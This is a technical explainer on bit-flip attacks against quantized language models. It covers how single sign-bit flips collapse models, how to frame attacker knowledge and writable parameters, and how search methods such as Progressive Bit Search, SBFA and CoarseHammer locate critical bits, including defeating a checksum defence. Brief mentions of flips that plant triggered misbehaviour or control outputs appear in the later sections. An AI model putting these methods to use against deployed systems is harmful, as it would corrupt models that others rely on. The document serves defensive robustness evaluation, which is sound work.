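# Measuring how many weights an attacker must corrupt to break a defended quantized language model

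## What a single point of failure in a quantized model is

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Its weights are the millions or billions of numbers it learned in training, which it multiplies with the incoming text. To save memory, many operators quantize the model by rounding each weight to a small integer, often one of eight bits. These integers are stored in ordinary computer memory, where radiation or a low supply voltage can change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. This change is called a bit flip, and an attacker can sometimes cause one deliberately.

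Nearly all such flips are harmless, but a few are not. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped one bit in Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with about seven billion weights. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.18 to about 21,800. Blind guessing among all the words and word pieces in the model's vocabulary would score 32,000. A single point of failure is a stored bit like this one, which causes catastrophic degradation when it alone is flipped in an otherwise clean model.

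Some defences try to remove single points of failure by spreading the influence of a layer's most sensitive parts over many weights. Their designers report the protection as the number of bits an attacker would have to change to cause the same failure again. Judging that number requires understanding how one bit can do so much damage, and the explanation is mostly arithmetic.

### How a layer stores and uses its weights

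A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These numbers are the activations, and each position in the list is an activation channel. Much of the model consists of linear layers. A linear layer takes in one such list and produces another, and each number it produces is a weighted sum of all the numbers that came in:

y = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

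The x's are the activations, one per channel, and the w's are stored weights. Each output has its own weights, but all outputs share the same activations. Some layers in OPT-125M, a small open model from Meta, have 768 input channels and 3,072 outputs, so each activation multiplies 3,072 weights, one per output. The layer uses the same weights for every token.

Eight-bit quantization replaces each weight with an integer code and a scale. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) uses a symmetric form, in which the software divides the largest absolute weight in a matrix by 127 to get the scale. This scale, called the quantization step, is the difference in weight between neighbouring codes. The software divides each weight by the step and rounds the result to get a code from −127 to 127. When the model runs, the software multiplies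 the code by the step. Liu and Chen do much the same but give each output its own step, so an unusually large weight makes rounding coarser only for the weights that share its output, not for the whole matrix.

The eight bits write the code in two's complement, the usual way for computers to handle negative integers. With bits numbered from 0 to 7,

code = −128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + … + 2·b₁ + b₀

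and b₇ is the sign bit. The code 5 is 00000101. Flip the sign bit and the result is 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123, and not the −5 that the name "sign bit" might suggest. The flip always moves the code by 128 steps, whatever the other seven bits are. Even a weight of exactly zero turns into −128, a code that symmetric quantization never produces by itself.

If the step is 0.005, the worst possible bit flip changes a weight by 128 × 0.005 = 0.64. That is slightly more than the size of the largest weight the group can contain, which is 127 × 0.005 = 0.635.

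Floating-point formats have no such ceiling. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) show that flipping the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight changes 0.5 to 32,768. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected faults into three open models and likewise found that particular exponent bits dominate the severity of the damage in that format. A corrupted weight that large can do severe damage without amplification, but in an eight-bit integer model the weight error stays modest and something else has to amplify it.

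### The activation multiplies the error

Take the weighted sum above and change one weight, wⱼ, by an amount Δw. The new output minus the old one is

(x₁w₁ + … + xⱼ(wⱼ + Δw) + … + xₙwₙ) − (x₁w₁ + … + xⱼwⱼ + … + xₙwₙ) = xⱼΔw

Every other term cancels, so the output error equals the activation times the weight error. For the code 5 and a step of 0.005, the error magnitudes are as follows.

| Bit flipped | New code | Change in steps | Change in weight | Output shift at activation 0.2 | Output shift at activation 6 |
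|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest) | 4 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 21 | 16 | 0.08 | 0.016 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 69 | 64 | 0.32 | 0.064 | 1.92 |
| 7 (sign) | −123 | 128 | 0.64 | 0.128 | 3.84 |

The two activation values come from the third block of OPT-125M (layer 2, counting from zero), where most channels stay between −0.2 and 0.2 but channel 706 reaches about 6. Channel 706 is an outlier channel, meaning that its values are far larger than those of its neighbours. Flipping bit 4 on this channel does more harm than flipping the sign bit on an ordinary channel in the same layer.

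The model applies the same weight to every token, so the shift varies with the activation from token to token. Liu and Chen consider the worst token, where the shift from a given flip equals the weight error times the largest absolute value the channel takes. They measure this largest value, the channel sensitivity, on 128 calibration passages of 2,048 tokens each from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Other text could produce a larger value.

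This calculation is exact only for one output of one layer. In OPT, the outputs of this layer next pass through a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Lowering an already negative output by 3.84 therefore has no effect, while raising it by 3.84 may turn a zero into one of the larger values in the layer. Dozens of further operations follow, some of which rescale the numbers and some of which mix them across tokens. The error can shrink or grow along the way, and the multiplication rule doesn't limit how large it is at the end of the model. The rule is useful for guessing which bits are dangerous, but confirming a guess requires flipping the bit and running the model.

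### When damage counts as failure

Running the model calls for a score. Perplexity comes from the probabilities p that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a test text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A perplexity of 25 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 25 tokens. Perplexity has no upper limit, so a model that assigns high probability to wrong tokens can score worse than one guessing uniformly at random.

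Liu and Chen count a perplexity above 100 on the WikiText-2 test text as a catastrophic failure. Their reason is that 100 lies above the clean score of every model they test, so ordinary variation between models or rounding schemes will not cross it. They also report the perplexities themselves, which is sensible because 100 is a convention, and other measurements show that it can give wrong results in more than one way.

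Three of the vision-language models that Wang and colleagues built their tests around, all based on Google's Gemma-2, have undamaged perplexities of 96.96, 102.91 and 178.24 on WikiText-2. Two of the three would count as broken before an attacker corrupted any weights. A meaningful cutoff has to be well above the undamaged perplexity of the model being tested.

A bit flip's effect on perplexity can also differ from its effect on task accuracy. For Llama-2-7B, Wang and colleagues took 64 bits chosen by a published search method and flipped them one at a time, restoring the model after each flip. Perplexity rose above 1,000 in 61 cases. Yet on 1,140 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, only one flip reduced the model's accuracy by half or more, while the other 63 reduced it by between a tenth and a half. Mistral-7B, tested with bits from a different search method, showed the opposite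 pattern. There, 44 of 64 flips reduced accuracy by at least half, but only 37 raised perplexity to 100 or more, so an evaluator using only that perplexity threshold would have missed at least seven of the flips that halved accuracy.

Guo and colleagues use accuracy instead of perplexity. They count a bit flip as successful if it pushes the model's accuracy below chance, which is 25 percent on MMLU and 50 percent on SST-2, a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative. Among the eight-bit integer weights of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, they found 2 such bits on MMLU and 31 on SST-2. A count of a model's single points of failure is therefore incomplete without the test and the cutoff.

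### From 204,000 flips to one

In the clearest demonstration that single points of failure exist, Liu and Chen began by letting every stored weight bit in OPT-125M's linear layers flip with probability 0.0003. They ran 500 trials with different random seeds. Those layers hold about 679 million bits, so each trial flipped roughly 204,000, including about 25,000 sign bits. The model's perplexity crossed the failure threshold in 26 trials (5.2 percent), and the worst perplexity was 6,442. The first version of the paper, with 100 trials, found a similar failure rate of about 5 percent but a lower worst perplexity of 1,808.

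The model survived most trials of 204,000 random bit flips but collapsed completely in a few. Damage that simply added up should be about equal in every trial, so this pattern looks more like hitting or missing a small target. To find it, Liu and Chen split the flips from a failed trial in half, kept the half that still broke the model, and repeated until one flip remained, which takes about eighteen halvings. Two of the failures they traced this way ended at different bits, but both bits were in weights that multiply channel 706 of the same layer. The random draw did not favour that channel over the other 767.

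A single point of failure is a bit that breaks the model when flipped alone. A failed trial doesn't establish one, because the bit found at the end of the search may have done damage only in combination with other flips. The check is to restore the clean model, flip only that bit, and measure again. Liu and Chen report three bits that break a model on their own, one in each of three models, and all three are sign bits. The first version of their paper used "single point of failure" for the rare collapse itself.

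| Model | Channel sensitivity | Rank of the channel in its layer | Clean perplexity | Perplexity after one flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 7.81 | 2 of 768 | 25.17 | 2,480 |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.44 | 1 of 4,096 | 5.18 | 21,800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 141.00 | 1 of 3,584 | 6.13 | 428,000 |

The multiplication rule fits these cases well, but three hand-picked cases cannot establish how many single points of failure lie on channels of ordinary size. They do show that no fixed activation value marks a channel as dangerous, since 7.81 was enough in one model and another model's channel reached 141.

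Critical bits are rare. If each collapse in the OPT-125M experiment came from one hit on one critical bit, then 26 failures in 500 trials correspond to roughly 180 critical bits among the 679 million. Channel 706 alone multiplies 3,072 weights in its layer, each with a sign bit. Even if all 180 critical bits were sign bits on that channel, they would make up about 6 percent of the sign bits there. So a sign flip on an outlier channel is dangerous, but the model would survive most of the possible sign flips on this one.

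For Llama-2-7B, the same calculation gives an estimate that conflicts with direct tests. In a later run of 1,000 random trials at the same error rate, Liu and Chen saw the undefended model fail once, which would suggest around three critical bits. But Wang and colleagues flipped 64 bits one at a time, and every flip raised perplexity to 100 or more. With 64 such bits, about 19 of the 1,000 trials should have failed. The most likely explanation is a difference in quantization step size. Wang and colleagues use one step for a whole matrix, so its largest weight sets the size of every flip. Liu and Chen use one step per output, and for most outputs that step is smaller. If this explanation is right, single points of failure depend on the storage format as well as the model, and a list of them made for one format may not hold for another.

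Outliers remain common. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found "massive" activations, meaning values above 100 that are also more than 1,000 times the median for the same token, in 20 of 24 recent open models. Its figures are not a ranking of fragility, because the multiplication rule uses the activation at the input of the layer that holds the weight. In 22 of the 24 models the largest value is in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result, and linear layers mostly receive a rescaled copy of that total. Google's Gemma 3 family has the largest values in the survey, up to about 700,000. Yet when Guo and colleagues attacked the eight-bit integer weights of Gemma3-12B, a size the survey left out, they found no single bit whose flip broke the model; on MMLU they needed five flips. The quantized model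 also keeps some small parameters, such as biases and normalization weights, in floating point. When the attack could change those as well, one flip was enough, and on MMLU they found 22 different bits that could each break the model.

### Weights a model needs and weights that can hurt it

"Critical weight" has two meanings in this literature, and they call for different tests.

A weight can be critical because the model depends on it. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight of Llama-7B to zero. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and average accuracy on a set of standard tests fell from 70 to 35 percent. When they kept that weight and zeroed the 7,000 other largest weights, perplexity rose only to 6.08. They call such weights super weights and found at most six in any model. The super weight of Llama-7B is in an early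 layer and produces one very large activation that persists through the rest of the network. Without the weight, that activation shrinks by three quarters and the model predicts filler words such as "the" more often.

Super weights are large, but looking for the largest weights is a poor way to find them. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the weights at the positions Yu and colleagues had published for five models, and all five models collapsed. For five other models, which had no published positions, they zeroed the two largest weights in the relevant layers. This had no measurable effect, even though the largest weights in one of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, were larger than those in OLMo-1B, which does collapse. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that super weights are not universal, but their result supports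 only the narrower claim that size does not identify super weights, because they did not search the second group with Yu and colleagues' method, which follows spikes in the activations.

In the other sense, a single point of failure is an ordinary weight that becomes harmful when its stored value changes. In the earlier example, the code 5 with a step of 0.005 gives a weight of 0.025, which contributes 0.15 to the output when the activation is 6. Setting the weight to zero barely affects the model, but flipping its sign bit shifts the output by 3.84, more than twenty-five times as much. A survey that ranks weights by the effect of removing them will therefore place this one near the bottom, even though it would be among an attacker's top targets.

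The two kinds can overlap. If a super weight has the largest magnitude in its group, its code is 127 or −127, and flipping the sign bit changes that to −1 or 1. This nearly deletes the weight, so the harm comes from losing a super weight. When the same flip hits a weight near zero, the harm comes from the large false value it creates.

### Bits, weights and channels

Researchers also call whole channels "critical". *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes LLaDA-8B, a model that does not write strictly from left to right as most do. Removing its channel 3848 makes it repeat itself endlessly whatever the prompt, while removing the corresponding channel of largest magnitude from Llama-3.1-8B lowers accuracy only slightly. Like the test for super weights, this tests whether the model needs the part removed. Because removing a channel changes what all its weights contribute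 at once, the test cannot show what corrupting one of those weights would do.

The units differ greatly in size. In the OPT-125M layer discussed above, one channel multiplies 3,072 weights, which occupy 24,576 bits. "One critical channel" can therefore mean thousands of weights, of which only a few are dangerous, and perhaps only the sign bit matters in each of those.

The number of changed bits can also differ from the number of changed weights, since changing one weight can flip anywhere from one to eight bits. More flipped bits don't necessarily mean a larger error. Changing the code 5 (00000101) to −6 (11111010) takes eight flips and moves the weight by 11 steps, while changing it to −123 (10000101) takes one flip and moves the weight by 128 steps.

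## Deciding what the attacker knows and may change

An undefended OPT-125M usually survives 204,000 random bit flips, yet one well-chosen flip destroys it. Both figures describe the same model and the same failure threshold, and only the attacker differs. A count of corrupted bits or weights therefore means nothing until the evaluator has stated what the attacker knows (K), which stored values the attacker may change (D, the writable domain) and what counts as failure (F). The count is then

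n(K, D, F) = the smallest number of bits in D that an attacker with knowledge K can find and flip to cause F

By definition, adding values to D cannot raise n for an attacker who is free to ignore them, because every attack that worked before still works. Giving the attacker more knowledge cannot raise n either, and a stricter failure criterion cannot lower it. So a narrow domain, an uninformed attacker or a strict failure criterion can make a defence look stronger than it is.

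### What the attacker knows

Liu and Chen use three levels of attacker knowledge. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the model, so the flips are random, like those caused by radiation. A gray-box attacker knows the architecture and the weights but not how the defence works. This attacker can compute gradients, which estimate how much the model's error would change if a given weight moved slightly. A white-box attacker also knows the defence and all its settings. Designers report their largest numbers for this defence-aware attacker.

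Giving the attacker white-box instead of gray-box access can greatly reduce the number of flips needed. RADAR, an older defence, keeps a checksum for each group of weights and sets the whole group to zero when the checksum no longer matches. In Liu and Chen's tests, Qwen2.5-7B with RADAR kept part of its accuracy after 100 flips chosen by a gray-box attacker. A white-box attacker needed only two flips, one to do the damage and another in the same group to restore the checksum.

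Meta and Alibaba publish the weights of their open models, Llama and Qwen, so an attacker can know them in full. An attacker's knowledge can also fall between these levels. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, describe earlier attacks that use part of the weights, or the weights of a different public model with the same architecture. Their own attack, CoarseHammer, works without weights, gradients or test data. It needs only the architecture, meaning which tensors (arrays of stored numbers) the model has, how large they are and how many bits each number takes. This is more than a black-box attacker knows and much less than a gray-box attacker knows.

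### What the attacker may change

At all three levels, Liu and Chen let the attacker change only the 8-bit integer weights of linear layers. "White-box" describes only what the attacker can read, not what they can change. Several other kinds of stored value can also affect the output, some of them much more broadly.

| Stored value | What one changed value affects | Writable in Liu and Chen's tests |
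|---|---|---|
| Integer weight | One output of one layer | Yes |
| Scale factor | Every weight that shares the scale | No |
| Normalization weight | One channel, and so every output of the layers that read it | No |
| Embedding value | One number in the vector for one token | No |
| Defence setting | The way one layer mixes its activations | No |

Scale factors are the clearest case. Liu and Chen store each output's scale s as a 32-bit floating-point number. With integer codes c, the layer computes

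y = s(x₁c₁ + x₂c₂ + … + xₙcₙ)

Multiplying a scale by k also multiplies the output by k. In the Llama-2-7B layer that contains the known single point of failure, 4,096 weights share one scale. Flipping one exponent bit of that scale can change it from 0.005 to 1.28, which raises the largest weight the format can express from 0.635 to about 163.

Liu and Chen's defence does not protect against an attacker who changes the quantization scale. It rotates a layer's activations, mixing the channels so that no single one dominates, and applies the reverse rotation to the stored weights so that the layer's output y stays the same. The scale multiplies that output, so multiplying the scale by k causes an error of (k − 1)y with or without the rotation.

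The harm from corrupting one scale depends on which bit is flipped. In *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models*, Ren, Paria and colleagues (2026) stored one layer of Llama-3-8B as 4-bit integers, with a 16-bit scale for every 128 weights, and flipped an exponent bit in one scale. Seventy weights changed, presumably because the other 58 had the code zero, which gives zero under any scale. Perplexity rose by only 0.06 percent. But the flipped bit changes a scale by a factor of 16, whereas the top exponent bit would change it by a factor of 65,536, and Ren and colleagues were not searching for a harmful target. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) did search for one in *Your Scale Factors are My Weapon*, which planted hidden misbehaviour in quantized vision transformers, image models built much like language models. By targeting the scales, their method needed 8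 to 20 times fewer flips than the best earlier attack. It was designed to mislead the model on images containing a trigger, so the ratio may not carry over to making a language model collapse.

An error in a normalization weight spreads in another direction. Before many of its linear layers, a language model rescales the activations to a standard size and multiplies each channel j by a learned weight γⱼ. In Llama-type models, five of the seven linear layers in each block take their input from such a step. An error in γⱼ changes channel j for every token, and each output of the layers fed by that step then shifts by the activation error times its weight for that channel.

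A rotation cannot dilute this error, because the error is already in the activations before the rotation. The rotation and its inverse cancel, so the layer correctly computes the result of a corrupted input. Moving the rotation ahead of the normalization weights would change what the model computes, because the order of scaling and rotating matters. Suppose two channels have normalization weights γ = (2, 1), and the rotation turns (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). For the input (1, 1), scaling and then rotating gives (2.12, 0.71), while rotating and then scaling gives (2.83, 0). Liu and Chen acknowledge the problem and say that normalization weights need a separate mechanism.

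Embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token before the first layer, make up a large part of a small model. OPT-125M has about 85 million weights in its linear layers, so roughly 40 million of its 125 million parameters lie outside the writable domain, nearly all of them embeddings. A flip in a rare token's vector might never show up on a test text that lacks the token. But OPT, like many models, also uses the same table to score candidates for the next token, where every row takes part in every prediction.

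The defence also stores values of its own. For each protected layer, Liu and Chen's rotation needs a list that reorders the channels, a list of signs and a list of mixing depths. In OPT-125M these lists come to about four million bits. If one entry changes, the mixing of the activations no longer cancels the reverse mixing in the weights. The signs are 8-bit integers, so flipping one bit can turn a 1 into −127. If the software multiplies by the stored number instead of reading only its sign, one mixed channel becomes 127 times too large. Liu and Chen's white-box attacker may read all these lists but may not change them, so their counts don't show whether the defence adds new single points of failure.

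Ren and colleagues simulated an error of this general kind in a simplified version of their own compression scheme, where the software uses the normalization weights to calculate how much space each block of weights takes up. One wrong value shifted the boundaries between blocks, which changed 99.99 percent of the 16.8 million weights in one layer of Llama-3-8B and raised perplexity from 6.89 to 108. They imitated the shift by substituting other blocks, and could not confirm that any single stored bit would cause it. Still, their advice to protect scales and layout information as well as the weights seems right, and an evaluation should cover the same data.

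### What CoarseHammer found

Abumandour and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the set of parameters an attacker may change determines how many the attacker must corrupt. They tested four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-Mini. The 8-bit weights hold more than 99.96 percent of the parameter bits in these models. Their attack, CoarseHammer, targets only the small tensors kept in high precision, which are the normalization weights and the attention-layer biases.

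In each simulated run, the program flipped up to 64 randomly chosen bits in those small tensors, one at a time, and measured accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions. The undamaged models scored between 56.5 and 63.3 percent. A run succeeded once accuracy fell to 25 percent or lower, the score from always giving the most common answer. On every model, at least 81.5 percent of the 200 runs succeeded. The median successful run took 24 flips on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the hardest of the four to break, and fewer on the others. When the program drew its 64 flips from all parameters, at most 12.5 percent of runs succeeded.

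This attacker did not know which bits mattered within the tensors. Its advantage came entirely from limiting its flips to less than one in 2,500 of the model's bits. A larger domain makes random flips less effective because most of them land where they do little, though it never hurts an attacker who searches it. A test that flips random bits across the whole model can therefore look reassuring even when a slightly better informed attacker succeeds most of the time.

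Even the failures in the purely random runs probably provide little evidence about integer weights. If the high-precision tensors hold less than 0.04 percent of the bits, then fewer than 2.6 percent of runs with 64 random flips would hit them. On the model that failed in 12.5 percent of runs, most failures must have come from flips elsewhere. Ordinary integer codes are an unlikely source, because Liu and Chen's undefended Llama-2-7B failed only once in 1,000 trials with about 15 million random flips each. Scales stored alongside the codes are more plausible, though the two studies use different models and tests of failure, and Abumandour and colleagues do not report scales separately.

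They examined why the small tensors are sensitive by counting the share of activations that change by more than 10 percent after one flip. Flips in high-precision tensors nearly always disturbed a larger share than flips in quantized weights, and did more damage. Among the quantized weights, the few harmful flips did not reliably disturb the largest share of activations, so an attacker has to search for them. Storing the weights in fewer bits made no difference to the attack. CoarseHammer succeeded in 96 percent of runs on Llama-3.2-3B with 6-bit and 4-bit weights, because both formats leave the normalization weights unchanged.

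These counts assume that every chosen bit flips, whereas in real memory only some cells can. Abumandour and colleagues also did not attack a rotated model, but rotation passes errors in normalization weights through unchanged, so there is no obvious reason why a rotated model would resist the attack better. Reconstruction may indeed take thousands of bits in the linear layers, but that count does not apply to an attacker who needs two dozen flips elsewhere. Guo and colleagues, whose search of Gemma3-12B needed fewer flips once floating-point values were writable, regard the wider domain as more realistic. That is hard to dispute for a complete model in ordinary memory. The narrow domain makes sense for measuring what a defence does for the weights it was built to protect.

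### What counts as failure

Like Guo and colleagues, Abumandour and colleagues count a model as broken when its accuracy falls to chance, instead of using Liu and Chen's perplexity threshold of 100. The two criteria can give different results for large faults as well as single flips. After a layout error simulated by Ren and colleagues, Llama-3-8B had a perplexity of 108, which would count as broken under Liu and Chen's threshold. It still scored 57 percent, down from 74, on 100 questions from ARC-Easy, a school science exam with mostly four choices per question. Another fault that Ren and colleagues simulated worsened perplexity by 25 percent while accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent, though the rise is most likely noise in such a small sample.

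Because clean perplexities differ, OPT-125M reaches 100 after a fourfold increase, but Llama-2-7B only after a nineteenfold one. The choice of threshold affects the count directly. Liu and Chen attacked a rotated OPT-125M with a gradient-guided search and measured its perplexity along the way:

| Flips | 0 | 30 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | about 25 | 42.35 | 64.84 | 93.92 | 139.35 |

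If failure means reaching a perplexity of 100, this model fails between 75 and 100 flips. If it means twice the clean perplexity, the model fails between 30 and 50. Its perplexity of 93.92 at 75 flips counts as survival under the first rule, although the model has become far worse at predicting text. Reporting the whole series lets readers apply their own threshold.

Accuracy at chance, by contrast, means roughly the same thing for every model, but it detects damage very late. A model that drops from 63 to 30 percent on MMLU is useless for most purposes and still counts as intact. A milder criterion can also change which attack looks best. Abumandour and colleagues compared CoarseHammer with an older search-based attack on six image classifiers at four levels of memory vulnerability. CoarseHammer reached chance accuracy more often in all 24 combinations, but the older attack succeeded more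 often in four of them when any 10 percent relative loss of accuracy counted as success.

Papers define chance accuracy differently. Guo and colleagues divide 100 percent by the number of choices. Abumandour and colleagues use the share of the most common answer in the test sample, which is 11.2 percent instead of 10 for one set of images with ten classes. The number of questions also affects how precisely accuracy can be measured. Near 25 percent, the standard error is about 4 points with 100 questions and 1.4 points with 1,000. Guo and colleagues require the output to match the reference answer exactly, and many of their attacked models score zero on four-choice questions, where guessing would earn 25 percent. Those models have probably stopped producing valid answers, so we can't tell from the score whether they have lost the knowledge or only the ability to answer in the right form.

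Some broken models produce no usable score. *BitHydra* (2025) reports that a few arbitrary bit flips often make a language model's calculations produce NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for an undefined result. The comparison "NaN > 100" is false in standard floating-point arithmetic, so an evaluation program that checks only whether perplexity exceeds 100 will record that the model withstood the attack.

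Neither criterion detects an attacker who wants the model to keep working. BitHydra's own attack aims to raise the cost of running the model. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) uses bit flips to control a model's output on selected prompts instead of degrading its output in general. Perplexity on Wikipedia text and average exam accuracy could both stay normal under either attack, so an evaluator concerned about such attacks has to measure output length or check the answers to the prompts at risk.

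## Finding the critical weights in the undefended model

An auditor with full access to a model could in principle find all single points of failure by flipping each bit in turn, measuring the damage and restoring the model, but this would take too long. When Guo and colleagues tested candidate flips on Qwen3-14B, each one took about 8 seconds on a single graphics processor, with only 100 questions per test. At that speed, testing only one bit in each of the model's 14.8 billion weights would take about 3,700 years.

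Practical methods therefore test a small share of the bits. They differ in how they choose that share, and this choice mostly determines what they overlook.

### Random flips and repeated halving

The simplest method is random injection followed by repeated halving, which led Liu and Chen to channel 706 of OPT-125M. It requires no assumptions about where the critical bits are, so it is a useful check on the other methods, which all rely on some assumption about what a critical bit looks like.

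Halving can fail in two ways. If the model collapses only when two bits are flipped together, and those bits fall into different halves, neither half breaks the model and the search stalls. If the set contains two separate critical bits, both halves may break the model, and an auditor who follows only one half misses the bit in the other.

Coverage is a bigger problem, because at Liu and Chen's flip probability of 0.0003, the chance that a particular bit flips at least once in 500 trials is only 1 − (1 − 0.0003)⁵⁰⁰, or 14 percent. About six in seven of the critical bits in OPT-125M therefore probably never flipped during the experiment. A higher flip probability would cover more bits per trial, but at some point there would be enough flips of ordinary bits to break the model on their own.

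The estimate from failure rates also counts critical bits that nobody has located. It gave roughly 180 critical bits for OPT-125M. Liu and Chen's undefended Qwen2.5-7B failed in 34 of 1,000 trials, which gives an estimate of about 115 critical bits among 52 billion weight bits.

### Ranking channels by sensitivity

Since large activations amplify weight errors, an auditor can begin with the weights on each layer's most sensitive channels. The three critical bits that Liu and Chen verified were on channels ranked second of 768, first of 4,096 and first of 3,584 in sensitivity. If sensitivity were unrelated to failure, the chance of three ranks this high would be about 1 in 5.6 billion. However, this would be little evidence of a link if Liu and Chen had searched only outlier channels.

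One of Liu and Chen's experiments on the defence gives better evidence that sensitive channels cause failures. They applied the same amount of mixing either to the most sensitive channels or to randomly chosen ones. On all four models they tried, 100 flips from a gradient-guided attack did more damage when the mixed channels were chosen at random. On Llama-2-7B, the attack left perplexity at 5.31 when the most sensitive channels were mixed and at 181,000 when random ones were.

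Ranking makes the search much smaller. An auditor could test the sign bits of all 3,072 weights on channel 706 in under seven hours, even at 8 seconds each. But the ranking doesn't identify which of these weights are dangerous, because the multiplication rule predicts errors only up to the layer's output. It also doesn't compare layers, so the top channel of one layer may be harmless if later operations shrink its errors. It will miss critical bits on channels of ordinary size and on channels that become large only on text unlike the calibration passages.

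*Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea in a two-step search called GDF. The first step uses an index to pick the layer most sensitive to bit corruption, and the second uses another index to pick the vulnerable weights inside that layer, with activation outliers as a guide. The method takes little compute because it needs no gradients, but if the first step picks the wrong layer, the second cannot correct the mistake.

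### Progressive Bit Search

Gradients let an auditor compare weights across the whole model. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) introduced Progressive Bit Search, the most widely used gradient-based search. Its objective is to raise the model's loss, which for a language model is the natural logarithm of its perplexity.

The search begins by running a batch of examples through the model and computing the gradient g of the loss for each weight. If a flip changes a weight by Δw, the estimated change in loss is

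g × Δw

For the code 5 with a step of 0.005, flipping the sign bit changes the weight by −0.64. With a gradient of −0.3, the estimate is a rise of 0.19. With a gradient of +0.3, it is a fall of the same size, so the flip doesn't help the attacker. The attacker can't choose the opposite change, because a bit that is already 0 or 1 can flip in only one direction.

Within each layer, the program shortlists the bits with the best estimates, flips them, records the actual loss and undoes the change. It then compares the layers and keeps the flip that raised the loss most. It computes new gradients on the damaged model and repeats the search until the model fails or the budget runs out. According to *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023), the search tries combinations of two or more flips if no single flip raises the loss. Llama-2-7B has 224 linear layers, so testing ten candidates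 separately in each would take 2,240 runs to choose one flip.

The shortlist is the weak point, because a gradient describes small changes and a sign flip is a large one. A better estimate includes the curvature h, which measures how fast the gradient itself changes:

change in loss ≈ g × Δw + ½ × h × (Δw)²

Training pushes gradients towards zero, so the second term can be far larger than the first. Suppose g is −0.01, h is 5 and Δw is −0.64. The gradient alone predicts a rise of 0.006, while the fuller formula predicts about 1.03. Progressive Bit Search would probably leave this bit off the shortlist and never measure its real effect.

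Liu and Chen's results show that such omissions happen in practice. They ran Progressive Bit Search on eight undefended models, and perplexity passed 100 after 2 to 18 flips. Yet in three of those models, OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, they had already verified a bit whose flip alone does this, under the same storage format, writable domain and failure threshold. An auditor relying on this search would have concluded that none of the three had a single point of failure.

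Part of the reason is that the search was built to find a set of flips that work together. It chooses the tenth flip for a model that already has nine, and that flip may do nothing on a clean model. The search can even flip a bit back to its original value. Rakin and colleagues report runs with more flips than bits that differ from the original at the end. An evaluator should therefore compare the stored bits before and after the attack instead of counting search steps.

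### SBFA and its limit of 100 candidates

Guo and colleagues designed SBFA to find single flips. It gives each weight the score

|g| × (the largest |Δw| from one flip that keeps the weight in the layer's normal range)

The normal range runs from the smallest to the largest weight in the undamaged layer. Suppose a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, and one of them is 0.5, stored as a 16-bit number. Flipping its top exponent bit would take it far out of range. Flipping the sign bit makes the largest permitted change, from 0.5 to −0.5, so the score is |g| × 1.

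The program avoids calculating most of these scores. No permitted change can exceed the width of the layer's range, so a weight's score cannot exceed |g| times that width. The program keeps a list of the 100 best scores so far and works through each layer in descending order of gradient magnitude. If the hundredth score is 0.02 and the layer's range has a width of 2, no weight with a gradient magnitude below 0.01 can get onto the list, so the program skips the rest of the layer once it reaches such a weight. On Qwen3-14B, this reduced the number of score calculations from 14.8 billion to 15,569.

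The shortcut loses none of the top 100 candidates, because it skips only weights that could not have qualified. It still needs a gradient for every weight, and it doesn't speed up the tests. The full search on Qwen3-14B took about 18 minutes, including 13 minutes to test the 100 candidates. If the best flip doesn't break the model, the program keeps it and repeats the search on the damaged model.

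The score relies on the gradient, so it underrates weights where curvature matters more. It also covers only one bit per weight, so it misses a second critical bit in the same weight. The range rule excludes some harmful flips too. If the most negative weight in a layer is −100 steps, the rule forbids flipping the sign bit of the code 5, because the result would be −123. Guo and colleagues included the rule to keep corrupted values from standing out to a defender who inspects the weights, but an auditor trying to find every critical bit has no reason to apply it.

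The table gives the number of bits that pushed accuracy below chance when flipped alone. Each cell gives the MMLU count first, then the SST-2 count.

| Model | 16-bit model | 8-bit model, integer weights only | 8-bit model, high-precision values included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 / 8 | 2 / 1 | 8 / 5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53 / 62 | 2 / 31 | 62 / 31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15 / 15 | 2 / none | 3 / 15 |
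| Qwen3-8B | 38 / 30 | 2 / 1 | 4 / 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 / 37 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 6 |
| Gemma3-12B | 22 / 7 | none / none | 22 / 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52 / 59 | 2 / 9 | 4 / 13 |

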